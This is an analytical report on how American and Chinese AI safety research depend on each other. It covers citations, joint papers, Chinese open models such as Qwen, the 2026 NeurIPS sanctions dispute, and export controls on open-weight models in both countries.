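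In the other direction, *Breaking Bad* uses a Chinese model, Qwen, in safety research supported by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military. The audit reports that some model families were much easier to steer than others. That comparison requires several families, and Qwen is one of the few available at many sizes. The Chinese contribution is the model being studied, while most of the methods on the reference list come from elsewhere.

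The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, also recognised a Chinese company's research without citing it in a paper. It put a study from ByteDance's responsible AI team on its list of the best machine-learning safety papers of 2023. The study was about unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge or behaviour from a trained model. But ByteDance's American staff did the team's safety work, so the listing may not be a link between the two countries.

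*When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) uses two American models, Llama and Google's Gemma, and a Chinese one, Qwen, to examine how a model's safety behaviour is entangled with the language of the conversation. The researchers studied the models with sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal activity into separate features that people can try to interpret. They trained 32 of these for Llama and 28 for Qwen, one for each layer. For Gemma's 42 layers, they downloaded Google's ready-made set, Gemma Scope. A citation count would include the Gemma Scope paper as one reference, although using the downloaded set saved the researchers from training about two-fifths of the autoencoders they needed.

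### Whether a test subject counts as reliance

Running Qwen in a safety experiment is arguably not reliance on Chinese safety research. An American team that jailbreaks Qwen is testing Alibaba's product, and its members may never have read a Chinese safety paper. Counting every such experiment as Chinese influence on American safety research would exaggerate that influence. Researchers often include a model only because it is popular. In 2026, 62% of the papers in Dunivin's data that used more than one model family included Qwen.

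The reply is that the experiment could not run without the model, which is true of some experiments but not others. Miller and colleagues sorted the ways researchers use language models into eight kinds. Five, including compressing a model and merging it with another, are impossible without the weights. Two more, fine-tuning and examining a model's internals, usually need them. Only prompting, or giving a model inputs and studying its outputs, works equally well on a closed system. An interpretability study therefore usually needs an open model, whereas a jailbreak benchmark could use Claude or GPT instead.

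But a study that needs an open model may not need a Chinese one. Without Qwen, *When Safety Speaks a Language* would still have had Llama and Gemma, but it could not have shown whether its findings held for a model developed outside the United States. Without its two Chinese models, *Unpredictable Safety* would still have had three others. Substitutes get harder to find as more of the good open models come from one country. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models by measures such as downloads and derivatives. They found that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and then widened their lead.

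The objection also separates a model too sharply from the safety work that went into it. Alibaba used two rounds of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to make the version of Qwen in *When Safety Speaks a Language* helpful and harmless. A researcher who studies how that model refuses dangerous requests is studying the results of Alibaba's safety training. The same is true of a Chinese researcher who studies refusals in Llama. Such work uses the other country's safety engineering even if it cites no safety paper.

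A study depends more on the model that scores its results than on any one model it tests. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) tested whether AI agents could be provoked into unsafe behaviour. The agents ran on 12 different models, including Llama, Gemini and Claude from the United States and Doubao, GLM and DeepSeek from China. GPT-5.4, an American model, judged whether each attempt to provoke them had succeeded. Removing Llama would lose one-twelfth of the results, but replacing GPT-5.4 would require scoring all 12 models again, and the new scores might not match the old ones.

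## How often American and Chinese researchers write together

A joint paper is better evidence of a working relationship than a citation is. Co-authors have agreed to put their names to the same work and have usually exchanged drafts, data or code, whereas researchers can cite a paper or download a model without ever contacting the people who made it. But a citation shows which paper drew on the other, while the author list of a joint paper by teams in Pittsburgh and Beijing doesn't show which team learned more from the other.

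### How joint papers inflate cross-border citations

Joint papers can also make two research communities look more interested in each other than they are. Suppose that 90 papers have only American authors, 90 have only Chinese authors and 10 have both, and that each paper makes 10 references. The American-only papers never cite the Chinese-only ones, but they do cite the joint papers, and the joint papers cite papers from all three groups. The table shows what a citation study would enter in its American-to-Chinese cell. All the numbers are invented.

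| Reference | Full counting | Fractional counting |
|---|---|---|
| American-only paper citing a Chinese-only paper | 0 | 0 |
| American-only paper citing a joint paper | 90 | 45 |
| Joint paper citing a Chinese-only paper | 45 | 22.5 |
| Joint paper citing a joint paper | 10 | 2.5 |
| Total | 145 | 70 |

Papers with an American author contain 1,000 references, and under full counting 14.5% of these seem to go to Chinese work. Fractional counting, which Hung used, only halves the figure. The last row also includes teams' citations of their own earlier papers. Under full counting, each such self-citation adds one to all four cells of the table.

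The figure of 145 is defensible, because an American who cites a joint paper uses work that somebody in China helped to produce. But it doesn't show that Americans read research done in China without American help. Leaving out the joint papers, as Zhao and colleagues did for NeurIPS, addresses that question but omits the closest contact between the two countries. A citation table could avoid both problems by giving joint papers their own row and column.

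The distortion is probably largest among the most influential papers. CSET found that joint papers made up 24% of each country's highly cited AI publications (the top 5%) in 2019. The two countries had about the same number of these papers, so for every 100 from each country, 24 were the same papers, leaving 176 different papers, of which 14% were joint.

Joint papers are much rarer in AI research as a whole. In *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*, AlShebli, Memon and colleagues found fewer than 1,000 a year before 2010. They found that the number then grew but remained a small fraction of either country's output. They also tried to find out why joint papers do so well.

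### Whether collaboration makes papers better

AlShebli and colleagues assigned each of 5.4 million AI papers published from 2000 to 2021 to the country of its last author, who usually heads the laboratory. A paper with a last author in the United States and a co-author in China counts as American-led, and the reverse as Chinese-led. Joint papers with a last author in a third country are excluded.

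The study measured impact by the citations a paper received in its first two years. It compared joint papers with others from the same year that had the same team size and last-author affiliation, because joint papers have larger teams, and Chinese-led papers with American co-authors are more likely to have a last author at a leading institution. Chinese-led papers with American co-authors had more impact throughout the period. American-led papers with Chinese co-authors had no advantage in the first decade, but a significant one in the last five years.

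Joint papers may be cited more because working together improves the research, or because stronger researchers find foreign partners more easily and would have written well-cited papers anyway. Matching by institution only partly separates these explanations, since a university employs both strong and weak researchers. AlShebli and colleagues also compared joint papers with other papers by the same last author, and the advantage remained, especially in recent years.

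That check rules out differences between last authors, but not between their projects or their other co-authors. A professor in Shanghai might have ten projects, two of which will get 60 citations each and the rest 20 each. If she invites an American colleague to join the top two, her joint papers will get three times as many citations as her others, even if the colleague has no effect on the number of citations.

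The migration data in the same study make selection more plausible. China-based scientists who had moved from the United States were more experienced, more productive and more cited than those who hadn't. American co-authors appeared on 54% of the movers' later papers, compared with 3% for scientists of similar career age, output and citations who had not moved. Among US-based scientists, the corresponding figures for Chinese co-authors were 42% and 1.5%. Many joint papers thus come from scientists who have moved between the two countries and who, in China at least, have stronger records than their colleagues.

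Joint papers may also attract citations because they have a home audience in each country. AlShebli and colleagues tested for this by excluding American citations of American-led papers and Chinese citations of Chinese-led papers, and found the same broad pattern. But the test still counts Chinese citations of American-led papers, which would include those from a Chinese co-author's colleagues. Counting only citations from third countries would be a cleaner test.

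Joint papers appeared at five leading AI conferences at a higher rate than other papers from either country. This is harder to attribute to a larger audience, because reviewers at these conferences can't see the authors' names. Joint papers are therefore probably better on average. This doesn't show that collaboration improved the papers, since strong researchers would do well in blind review with or without a foreign partner.

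A more convincing study would follow researchers who lost their collaborators for reasons unrelated to the quality of their work. AlShebli and colleagues cite research on one such disruption, in which joint American and Chinese papers in the life sciences declined markedly after the US National Institutes of Health began investigating scientists in 2018, mostly over resources from China. If AI researchers' citations fell after a similar disruption, compared with those of colleagues who kept their collaborators, collaboration itself would be the more likely cause.

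American papers had the most impact when written with Chinese partners, while Chinese papers had more impact with partners in India, South Korea, Australia, Britain and Canada than with Americans. AlShebli and colleagues suggest that the United States may therefore have more to lose from a split, though they call the analysis exploratory. If selection explains much of the advantage of joint papers, both countries would lose less than the citation figures imply.

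### A peak in joint papers and a growing shortfall

The long rise in joint American–Chinese AI papers seems to have ended around 2019. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.4 million publications from the Web of Science and divided the years since 2000 into four phases. Western countries led the network until 2009, and China became a second pole between 2010 and 2016. Collaboration peaked between 2017 and 2021 despite growing political strain, and a phase they call "strategic bifurcation" began in 2022. According to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026), Zhang puts the peak of the American–Chinese partnership in AI at 2019 and finds that the share of joint papers has fallen in recent years.

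Other data only partly support a peak in 2019. The Strategist's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* gives the same year, but for a range of critical technologies rather than AI alone. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) reported a slight decline in joint AI papers after 2019 but warned that it might reflect a lag in the data. Gallo and colleagues, using OpenAlex, found that the number was still rising up to 2021. The databases cover different conferences and journals, which could easily move a peak by a year or two.

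American and Chinese researchers still write many papers together, despite the "bifurcation". China was the strongest AI collaborator of researchers in the United States, Britain and the European Union, according to *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025), which summarises data from 2000 to 2024. However, Gallo and colleagues found that between 2017 and 2021, researchers in the United States wrote with those in 46 other countries significantly more than a null model predicted, and researchers in China did so with 17. Neither country was on the other's list.

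The two findings are compatible because large countries have many joint papers with almost every other country. For example, French researchers wrote 198 AI papers with Italian researchers in 2021 and only 52 with Tunisian researchers. But papers with France made up 15% of Tunisia's international collaborations and 5% of Italy's, so France mattered more to Tunisia than to Italy.

Joint papers, like citations, can grow in number while falling further below the expected number. In a simplified version of Gallo and colleagues' null model, the expected number of joint papers is

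(American international collaborations × Chinese international collaborations) ÷ all countries' international collaborations

Here is an invented example:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American collaborations | 10,000 | 20,000 | 22,000 |
| Chinese collaborations | 4,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| All countries' collaborations | 100,000 | 250,000 | 300,000 |
| Expected joint papers | 400 | 1,600 | 2,200 |
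| Actual joint papers | 380 | 1,200 | 1,100 |
| Actual as a share of expected | 95% | 75% | 50% |

The actual number of joint papers triples by Year 2 and then dips, while the share falls throughout. The expected number grows quickly because the formula multiplies the two countries' totals, and China's total rises more than sevenfold. The shortfall can grow without any partnership ending if China's new laboratories find most of their foreign partners outside the United States.

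Researchers' impressions are not a reliable substitute for these counts. Ren Mengye of New York University, communications chair for NeurIPS 2025, told The Wire China that he had personally observed "very few, if any" collaborations between the two countries. WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI Than You Think* counted 141 joint papers at that conference. Both descriptions are understandable, since those papers were under 3% of the total. Ren also said people worried about whether even to give a talk at a Chinese university. Such caution could prevent new partnerships long before the effect appears in publications.

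### Joint work on safety

Neither the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) nor Concordia AI appears to have published the share of safety papers that American and Chinese researchers write together. For safety collaborations, ETO refers readers to its Country Activity Tracker. ETO's *Keeping up with AI around the world* describes the tracker as an online tool for looking up joint research between any countries. ETO also offers a separate dataset on cross-border research in fields such as AI, robotics and cybersecurity.

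A co-authorship rate based on the Emerging Technology Observatory's (ETO) *Country Activity Tracker* should use the tracker's figures for both joint papers and total papers. Dividing the tracker's joint papers by the 11,829 American safety papers in ETO's Research Almanac would mix two different collections. The tracker still listed the Web of Science among its sources as of its December 2025 update, but ETO had already removed that database from the data behind the Almanac.

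One person could also count joint papers by checking every entry in Concordia's list of Chinese papers for authors at American institutions. At around 57 papers a month, this would take a few days. Concordia's selection rules would limit the count to work on frontier models and might exclude American-led papers on which a Chinese researcher played a minor part.

The best available guess is based on AI research as a whole. If the NeurIPS rate of 2.7% applied to ETO's roughly 56,000 safety papers, about 1,500 would be joint American-Chinese papers, making up 13% of the American total and 22% of the Chinese total. This guess is probably too high, because American and Chinese institutions seem to account for a larger share of NeurIPS papers than of safety papers.

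The best-known joint work on safety consists largely of statements and reports rather than experiments. China Focus gives several examples:

- The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (2025) has 88 signatories from 11 countries.
- The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading researchers, produced a statement in Beijing in 2024 on five "red lines" that AI development should not cross.
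- Concordia AI and the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, have written reports on international scientific assessments of AI risk and on safety as a global public good.

These documents show that researchers from both countries can agree on what the problems are. They are weaker evidence of technical collaboration, because someone can sign a statement after one meeting and a few rounds of comments, while a joint experiment may take months. Li's claim in China Focus that research cooperation has "intensified" could therefore be true even if joint technical papers were becoming rarer.

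Counting technical papers and signed documents together can also distort the numbers. A technical paper with three authors in the United States and two in China creates six American–Chinese pairs of authors. If 30 of the Singapore signatories worked in the United States and 10 in China (both numbers are invented), that one document would create 300 pairs, the same number as 50 such papers. Counting papers instead of pairs avoids this, but then signing a document counts as much as a year of laboratory work.

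Trust also affects the two kinds of work differently. Li points out that Western researchers have to consider whether a Chinese co-author's positions are independent or reflect the state's message. This is a serious difficulty for a governance report, but it should matter less for an experiment with published code and data, because others can rerun it.

### The NeurIPS sanctions dispute

In March 2026, NeurIPS came close to excluding many Chinese researchers. The foundation that runs the conference is based in California and must follow American sanctions law. In its handbook for the 2026 conference, released on March 23, the foundation said it could not provide "services" to people representing sanctioned institutions. These services included peer review and publication, according to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026).

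The handbook linked to a government search tool that covers many more restrictions than NeurIPS has to enforce. Applying all of them would have shut out companies such as Huawei and SenseTime. According to The Wire China, the rule would also have applied to their collaborators, so an American professor could have had a paper excluded because of one co-author at Huawei.

Within days, the China Computer Federation and the Chinese Association of Automation urged their members not to submit papers to the conference or do academic work for it, according to The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026). *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics* reports that at least six scholars publicly turned down invitations to be area chairs, who oversee the reviewing.

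In its *Statement* (2026), dated March 27, the government-affiliated China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) stopped accepting applications for funding to attend NeurIPS 2026. It also announced that papers accepted there would no longer count as "representative achievements" when researchers apply for CAST-funded projects. But it would still recognise a paper's influence if a Chinese national society had evaluated it fairly.

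NeurIPS narrowed the restriction the same day. Baptista reported for Reuters that it would now apply only to people and groups on the US Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals, which the government often uses against militants and drug traffickers. NeurIPS (2026) apologised and blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers, adding that "there was never an intention to restrict participation" beyond its legal obligations. The corrected policy matches the conference's earlier practice, so American law hadn't required the wider ban.

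American sanctions have threatened scientific publishing before. According to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*, the Treasury in 2004 reversed a ruling that would have required journals to get permission to edit papers from countries under trade embargoes. The reversal let journals keep reviewing and copyediting papers from countries such as Iran and Cuba.

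The speed of the reversal suggests that NeurIPS could not easily do without Chinese researchers, who presented more papers than Americans at the 2025 conference, according to The Wire China. It is less clear how much Chinese researchers need NeurIPS. In April, CAST had not changed its position, and a scientist who had been an area chair told The Wire China that many of his peers had decided not to submit because they feared it would look "politically incorrect" and harm their careers. CAST and other national bodies were also asking the organisers of Chinese conferences how to make them more competitive.

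The China Computer Federation's downgrade of IJCAI, another large AI conference, did not reduce Chinese submissions in 2026, according to *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*, an article on the Chinese technology news site Leiphone. Chinese researchers submitted more papers than anyone else, and visa problems did more than the downgrade to keep them away.

No count of Chinese papers at NeurIPS 2026 appears to be available yet, as the conference opens in Sydney on December 6. A fall in the number would be hard to interpret, because researchers who send their work to a Chinese conference instead may still have American co-authors and readers. A study would have to follow the same researchers' papers wherever they publish to distinguish a change of venue from a loss of contact.

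A boycott might not reduce citations much, since most people can read a preprint wherever its authors later publish it. Joint papers are more vulnerable because the co-authors have to agree on where to submit them. An American doctoral student may need a NeurIPS paper to get a job, while a Chinese co-author may get no credit for one in a CAST application. One researcher at a Chinese university, who was still undecided about submitting, told The Wire China that his collaborators came from different regions, institutions and companies, each with their own priorities and constraints.

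## Whether dependence is becoming one-sided or mutual

Chinese safety papers probably cite American work more than American papers cite Chinese work, if only because there is more American work to cite. Someone who calls the relationship "increasingly mutual" could mean any of these:

- More equal flows: the numbers or shares of references going each way are getting closer.
- More equal home preference: authors in both countries favour domestic papers to a more similar degree.
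- More equal loss: if each country's researchers lost access to the other's work, the damage would be more similar.

Only the last of the three measures is about dependence itself, and it is the hardest to estimate. All three describe how balanced the relationship between the two countries is, not how much they cite or depend on each other. For example, two countries whose researchers never cite each other count as perfectly mutual on the first measure.

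### How flows can change when habits don't

Suppose that authors in both countries are 1.5 times as likely to cite a given domestic paper as a given foreign one, and that only citations between or within the two countries count. If there are *r* citable American papers for each Chinese one, then:

share of Chinese papers' references going to American work = *r* ÷ (*r* + 1.5)

share of American papers' references going to Chinese work = 1 ÷ (1 + 1.5*r*)

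The first two rows of this table show the formulas' results for *r* = 3 and *r* = 1. The other two also change the preferences. All the numbers are invented.

| American papers per Chinese paper | American home preference | Chinese home preference | Chinese references to American work | American references to Chinese work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 67% | 18% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 40% | 40% |
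| 1 | 2 | 1.2 | 45% | 33% |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 25% | 25% |

The exchange is very lopsided in the first row and equal in the second, although authors' citing habits are the same in both. Real safety research may have partly undergone the same shift, since the American lead in new safety papers shrank a great deal between 2019 and 2024.

The shares are much closer in the third row than in the first, but the preferences are further apart. The last row is as balanced as the second on both measures, but authors in each country now give the other much less attention.

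Raw counts can also mislead because they depend on how much each country publishes. If each country's papers made 1,000 references in the first row, Chinese papers would cite American work 667 times and American papers would cite Chinese work 182 times. But a country that publishes three times as many papers will probably make about three times as many references. If American papers made 3,000 references, 545 would be to Chinese work. The two flows would then look similar, even though Chinese authors took two-thirds of their references from American work and American authors took less than a fifth from Chinese work. A study that reports only the raw flows could therefore make a one-sided relationship look mutual.

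Even when the flows and preferences are equal, one country could lose more than the other if both stopped sharing research. In the second row, American researchers might cite Chinese work only for models they ran, while Chinese researchers might cite American work only for ideas they had read about. If sharing stopped, the Americans would have to find new models for their next experiments, but the Chinese researchers could go on using the ideas.

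### The case for growing mutuality

The argument that the two countries are coming to depend on each other more equally has five steps:

1. Authors cite more of whatever there is more of, even if they favour their own country's papers.
2. China's safety output is growing much faster than America's.
3. American papers will therefore give more of their references to Chinese work, and Chinese papers will give fewer to American work.
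4. American researchers also run experiments on Chinese open models, and many of the best open models are now Chinese.
5. So researchers in each country need the other's work to a more similar degree.

The fourth step has good support. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, says in *Why Washington Fears China's Open Source AI* that Chinese companies overwhelmingly dominate open models. He describes Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, as almost as good as the best from Anthropic or OpenAI. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford brief by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), suggests that wide adoption of Chinese models may change who relies on whom for technology. Chinese analysts claim more broadly in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) that China used to rely on imported technology and now both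 imports and exports it.

The argument from the third step to the fifth is weak. In the worked example, American work's share of Chinese references falls from 67% to 40% because Chinese researchers have more domestic papers to choose from. That doesn't mean they could manage without the American ones. A Chinese paper might cite ten recent Chinese studies of a jailbreak and one American paper that introduced it, and the American paper might be the only one it couldn't do without.

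The fourth step is closer to dependence, but researchers can run Qwen without relying on Chinese safety research, and another model might work just as well.

The first step is also weak because it assumes that the home preference stays constant. If the preference doubled from 1.5 to 3 while the two countries' numbers of citable papers became equal, Chinese work's share of American references would rise from 18% to only 25%, compared with 40% under a constant preference.

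### The case for separation

People who think the two research communities are separating can point to evidence that home preference, or something like it, is getting stronger. Gallo and colleagues found that American and Chinese AI papers cited each other less than expected, by a margin that widened up to 2021, and joint papers showed the same pattern. Researchers at Chinese institutions are also much more likely than others to choose Chinese open models. Together with new political obstacles, this evidence seems to imply that researchers in each country need the other's work less and less, so it hardly matters which side depends more.

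But American use of Chinese work can grow even as the shortfall widens. An American laboratory may use far less Chinese work than it would without political barriers and still use more than it did a few years ago. It would therefore lose more if that work disappeared.

A laboratory could also ignore a hundred relevant Chinese papers and still build its whole research programme on one Chinese model. The citation data end in 2021, before Chinese companies began releasing the models that American researchers now use. The data are good evidence of separate reading habits up to then, but much weaker evidence about dependence in 2026.

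### The case for lasting one-sidedness

Another view is that Chinese safety research will keep depending on American research for a long time, regardless of how many papers each country publishes per year. Many methods that safety researchers use, including the transformer and Constitutional AI, came from American institutions. Authors also cite older papers, and the older safety literature is more heavily American.

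The delay can be large. An author who drew equally on all the safety papers from 2019 to 2024 would have 1.75 American papers to choose from for each Chinese one, while an author who read only the 2024 papers would have about 1.2. With the same home preference of 1.5, a Chinese author's references to the two countries' papers would be 54% American in the first case and 44% in the second. Chinese citations of American work would therefore fall more slowly than current output suggests.

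The last premise, that researchers depend on whoever invented the methods they use, is mostly false for published ideas, which nobody can withdraw. A Chinese student can learn how the transformer works from a Chinese textbook, or use it through a code library without reading the original paper.

Researchers still cite some heavily cited classics to show where an idea came from, even though the papers are no longer useful in their own right. The first Llama paper is an example, because somebody starting an experiment now would choose a later Llama or a different model. A classic's citation total can only rise, so cumulative counts would make China's dependence on American research appear to grow even if Chinese researchers no longer needed anything new from the United States.

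Computer chips provide better evidence of one-sided dependence than citations do. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) visited the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July and wrote in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that Chinese companies still train their most advanced models largely on Nvidia Blackwell-class chips, which they reach through partners abroad. Practitioners at the conference put Huawei's chips roughly two generations behind the leaders. A paper's reference list normally does not show this dependence on hardware.

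Chips also link the two kinds of dependence. A leading Chinese model that an American safety researcher downloads was probably trained on American-designed chips. If Washington cut off those chips, Chinese companies would be hurt first, but the next model available to the researcher might then be worse or late.

Chip shortages may directly affect safety work in China. Several people whom Graylin and colleagues met argued that laboratories short of computing power are more likely to skimp on testing. They have an interest in saying so because they want more chips, but the argument is plausible. A company without enough computing power to both train its next model and test its last one can more easily postpone the testing.

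### What researchers could replace

A more direct test of dependence is to ask what researchers would do, and how long it would take them, if they could no longer use a particular artifact.

If Alibaba stopped releasing new versions of Qwen, everyone would still have access to the old ones, because developers lose control of a model's weights once they publish them (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). But if an American funding agency banned Qwen, the researchers it funded would have to stop using even the copies on their own machines.

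The table is based on this harsher case, except for the last row, which is about a model that doesn't exist yet. The times are rough guesses for a small university team.

| What researchers lose | What they could do instead | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| One of several models in a jailbreak test | Run the same prompts on another model | Days |
| Code for a published method | Rewrite it from the paper | Days to weeks |
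| A set of benchmark questions | Write and check new ones | Weeks to months |
| A model for which somebody has trained interpretability tools | Train the tools again for another model | Weeks to months |
| A model that scores a long series of results | Score everything again with another model | Weeks, and old and new scores may not match |
| The next open model near the frontier | Wait for another company to train and release one | Possibly years |

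Most of what researchers in the two countries take from each other is in the upper rows. Chinese researchers use Llama in many papers, for example, but a team that lost access to it could switch to Qwen, which much of the field already uses. The switch would be little more than a nuisance, whether the team was starting a project or in the middle of one.

An American team that lost access to Qwen could use Llama or Google's Gemma to develop a new method, or to show that an attack works on more than one model. But those models would not be enough for a team that wanted to examine the internals of a model close to the frontier, because most such models with downloadable weights are Chinese. A university can't simply train its own, since Takshashila's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) puts the cost of training a frontier open model at about $200 million.

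An end to Chinese releases would affect American researchers very unevenly. Safety staff at Anthropic or OpenAI can examine their own company's models, so their experiments would barely change. University and nonprofit researchers would have to work on older models or ask a company for access. Their results might then be out of date before publication, because a defence that works on last year's model may fail on this year's.

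In China, the effect would depend on who ended the releases. If the government blocked exports, Chinese universities could presumably keep using the models at home. If a company stopped publishing weights to make more money, Chinese researchers outside the company would lose access too.

By this test, American researchers outside the big companies now seem to depend on China for one important thing, while Chinese researchers can replace most of the open American models they use. Citation shares suggest nearly the reverse. This conclusion covers only open artifacts, and would differ for chips or for closed American models that Chinese teams use as judges.

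### What could change access

Both governments have taken or considered steps that affect access. Several are only proposals, and one is already over.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| China: registration before exporting listed technologies | In force since October 16 |
| China: 23 AI technologies added to the export-control catalogue | Proposed; comment period closed on November 15 |
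| China: different rules for open models at different levels of risk | Under discussion |
| United States: Alibaba and Baidu on the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies | Added on June 8; Alibaba has sued |
| United States: university audits of work with listed foreign institutions | Requested of 30 universities by August |
| United States: ban on foreign use of two American AI models | Imposed in June, lifted by early July |
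| United States: disclosure rules for companies that use Chinese models | Under consideration |

### China's export controls

In Announcement No. 48, published on October 16, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of banned or restricted technology exports (商务部, 2026). Twenty-three are in AI, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The rest are in biomedicine and solar power.

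The registration rule in the same announcement took effect at once and lasts until the revised catalogue comes into force. Before exporting a listed technology, companies must register its recipient, destination, purpose and approximate value. The rule applies when they sell the technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or come under foreign ownership or control. It also covers exports that were already under way.

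The draft treats open models gently. Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, set out the ministry's explanation of how it would treat each route abroad:

- Technology that is already public, through open release or academic papers, would fall outside the controls.
- New open releases of AI technology would get automatic licences, more or less as soon as the developer applied.
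- Access through an app, a website or an API, a connection that lets other people's software use a model remotely, would need no export licence.
- Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export, with automatic licences for lower-risk cases such as a company's own overseas cloud.

Under these terms, existing releases of Qwen and DeepSeek would stay available, and new ones could follow. A headline in Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, described the controls as "not the end of open weight". According to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), an account affiliated with state media reported on October 22 that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing.

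However, a government that grants licences automatically today can attach conditions later. Catherine Thorbecke makes this point in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), arguing that Beijing is showing it could cut off access to its models, though it isn't doing so. She thinks a cut-off would hurt start-ups and research institutions abroad even more than the Chinese AI industry.

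Some of the listed technologies overlap with safety research. The ministry proposes to ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and to restrict exports of technology that uses AI to find software vulnerabilities. Safety researchers build both kinds of tools to learn how a model could be misused. Tools that are already public are excluded, but a Chinese team with a new one might hesitate to share it. Publishing a paper isn't listed as requiring registration, so the proposal should affect citations less than code sharing.

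The draft could also affect some kinds of experiment more than others. If Beijing tightened the rules for open releases but left API access unrestricted, jailbreak studies of new Chinese models could continue abroad, while most interpretability work on them would stop because it needs the weights.

### China's debate on open weights

Tech Policy Press's *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* lists several reasons for Chinese companies to release their model weights: publicity, customers for Chinese cloud services, and a shortage of chips that makes it hard to serve users while also training the next model. If the shortage matters as much as this suggests, looser American chip controls could weaken that reason.

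Commercial incentives, however, favour closed models. In The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, technicians at Moonshot say the company's researchers favour open release, while its marketing team wants the higher revenue of closed models. Moonshot still released Kimi K3 openly. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese laboratories earn little from text models at home and a growing share of their revenue abroad, so free downloads cost them more in lost revenue each year.

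At the July conference, laboratory leaders said that the government had not pressured them to close their models, and described Alibaba's more closed approach to some models as a business decision. Yet Reuters and the Financial Times reported the same month that officials were considering limits on foreign access to the most capable models. Graylin and colleagues suggested that the laboratories didn't know, that officials disagreed among themselves, or that the planned restriction was narrower than a general move to closed weights. The October draft fits the last explanation best, though it doesn't rule out the others.

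Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* describes signs that China may introduce "tiered governance" (分级管理) to balance the security risks of open models against their benefits. The models most useful for studying dangerous capabilities would presumably fall in the strictest tier. This could be a sensible safety policy but still leave foreign safety researchers worse off.

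### American restrictions

The American measures mostly affect use and contact. In June the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two AI models, according to a weekly bulletin from Shenzhen's trade-promotion centre (深圳市商务发展促进中心, 2026). A later issue reported that the department had revoked its order on Anthropic's main models by July 6. Such an order can cut off a foreign researcher's access to a closed model overnight, but it cannot remove an open model such as Llama from a computer in Beijing.

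The Defense Department added Alibaba and Baidu to its list on June 8, according to CISTEC's *中国における米国企業に対する両用品目の輸出禁止、政府調達禁止* (2026), a note from a Japanese trade-security organisation. By the end of the month, the Shenzhen centre had reported that Alibaba had sued. *Breaking Bad* used Alibaba's Qwen with support from DARPA, which is part of the department. Being on the list doesn't make a company's models illegal to download, but a team planning a similar project now might well choose another model to avoid an argument with its funder.

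The university audits are more relevant to joint papers than to citations. The Shenzhen centre reported that by late August the Defense Department had asked 30 universities to review all their work with institutions on its "1286 list" of foreign bodies it considers a risk to research security. An American professor can cite a paper from a listed university without telling anyone, but one who writes a paper with its staff may now have to explain the partnership to administrators.

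More restrictions could follow. In a July podcast, the research firm Trivium China said Washington was likely to restrict Chinese models coming in and Beijing was likely to restrict them going out. On December 2, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described American technology policy as facing a choice between making deals with China and enforcing controls on chips and computing more strictly, and considered a middle path more likely than either.

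### What American developers release

American companies already have strong models, so they could do more than either government to reduce American researchers' dependence on Chinese ones. Most sell access to their models instead of releasing them. Takshashila attributes this to the cost of training, which companies recover by charging users. Tech Policy Press notes that American companies keep even their older models closed, which is more surprising because those models have less commercial value.

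Meta was the main exception for years, but it has become more cautious. In a public letter in July 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. But the following month, OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss. According to bturtel's personal newsletter, *Flooding the AI Frontier*, OpenAI admitted that Chinese open models were part of the reason.

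One such release is useful, but safety researchers need a steady supply. They want the same family in several sizes, with new versions often enough that their findings apply to the systems people use. Chinese researchers who lose Llama can turn to Qwen and several other domestic families, while Americans have fewer up-to-date domestic replacements for Qwen. If Meta releases less, American safety researchers will therefore probably be affected more than Chinese ones.
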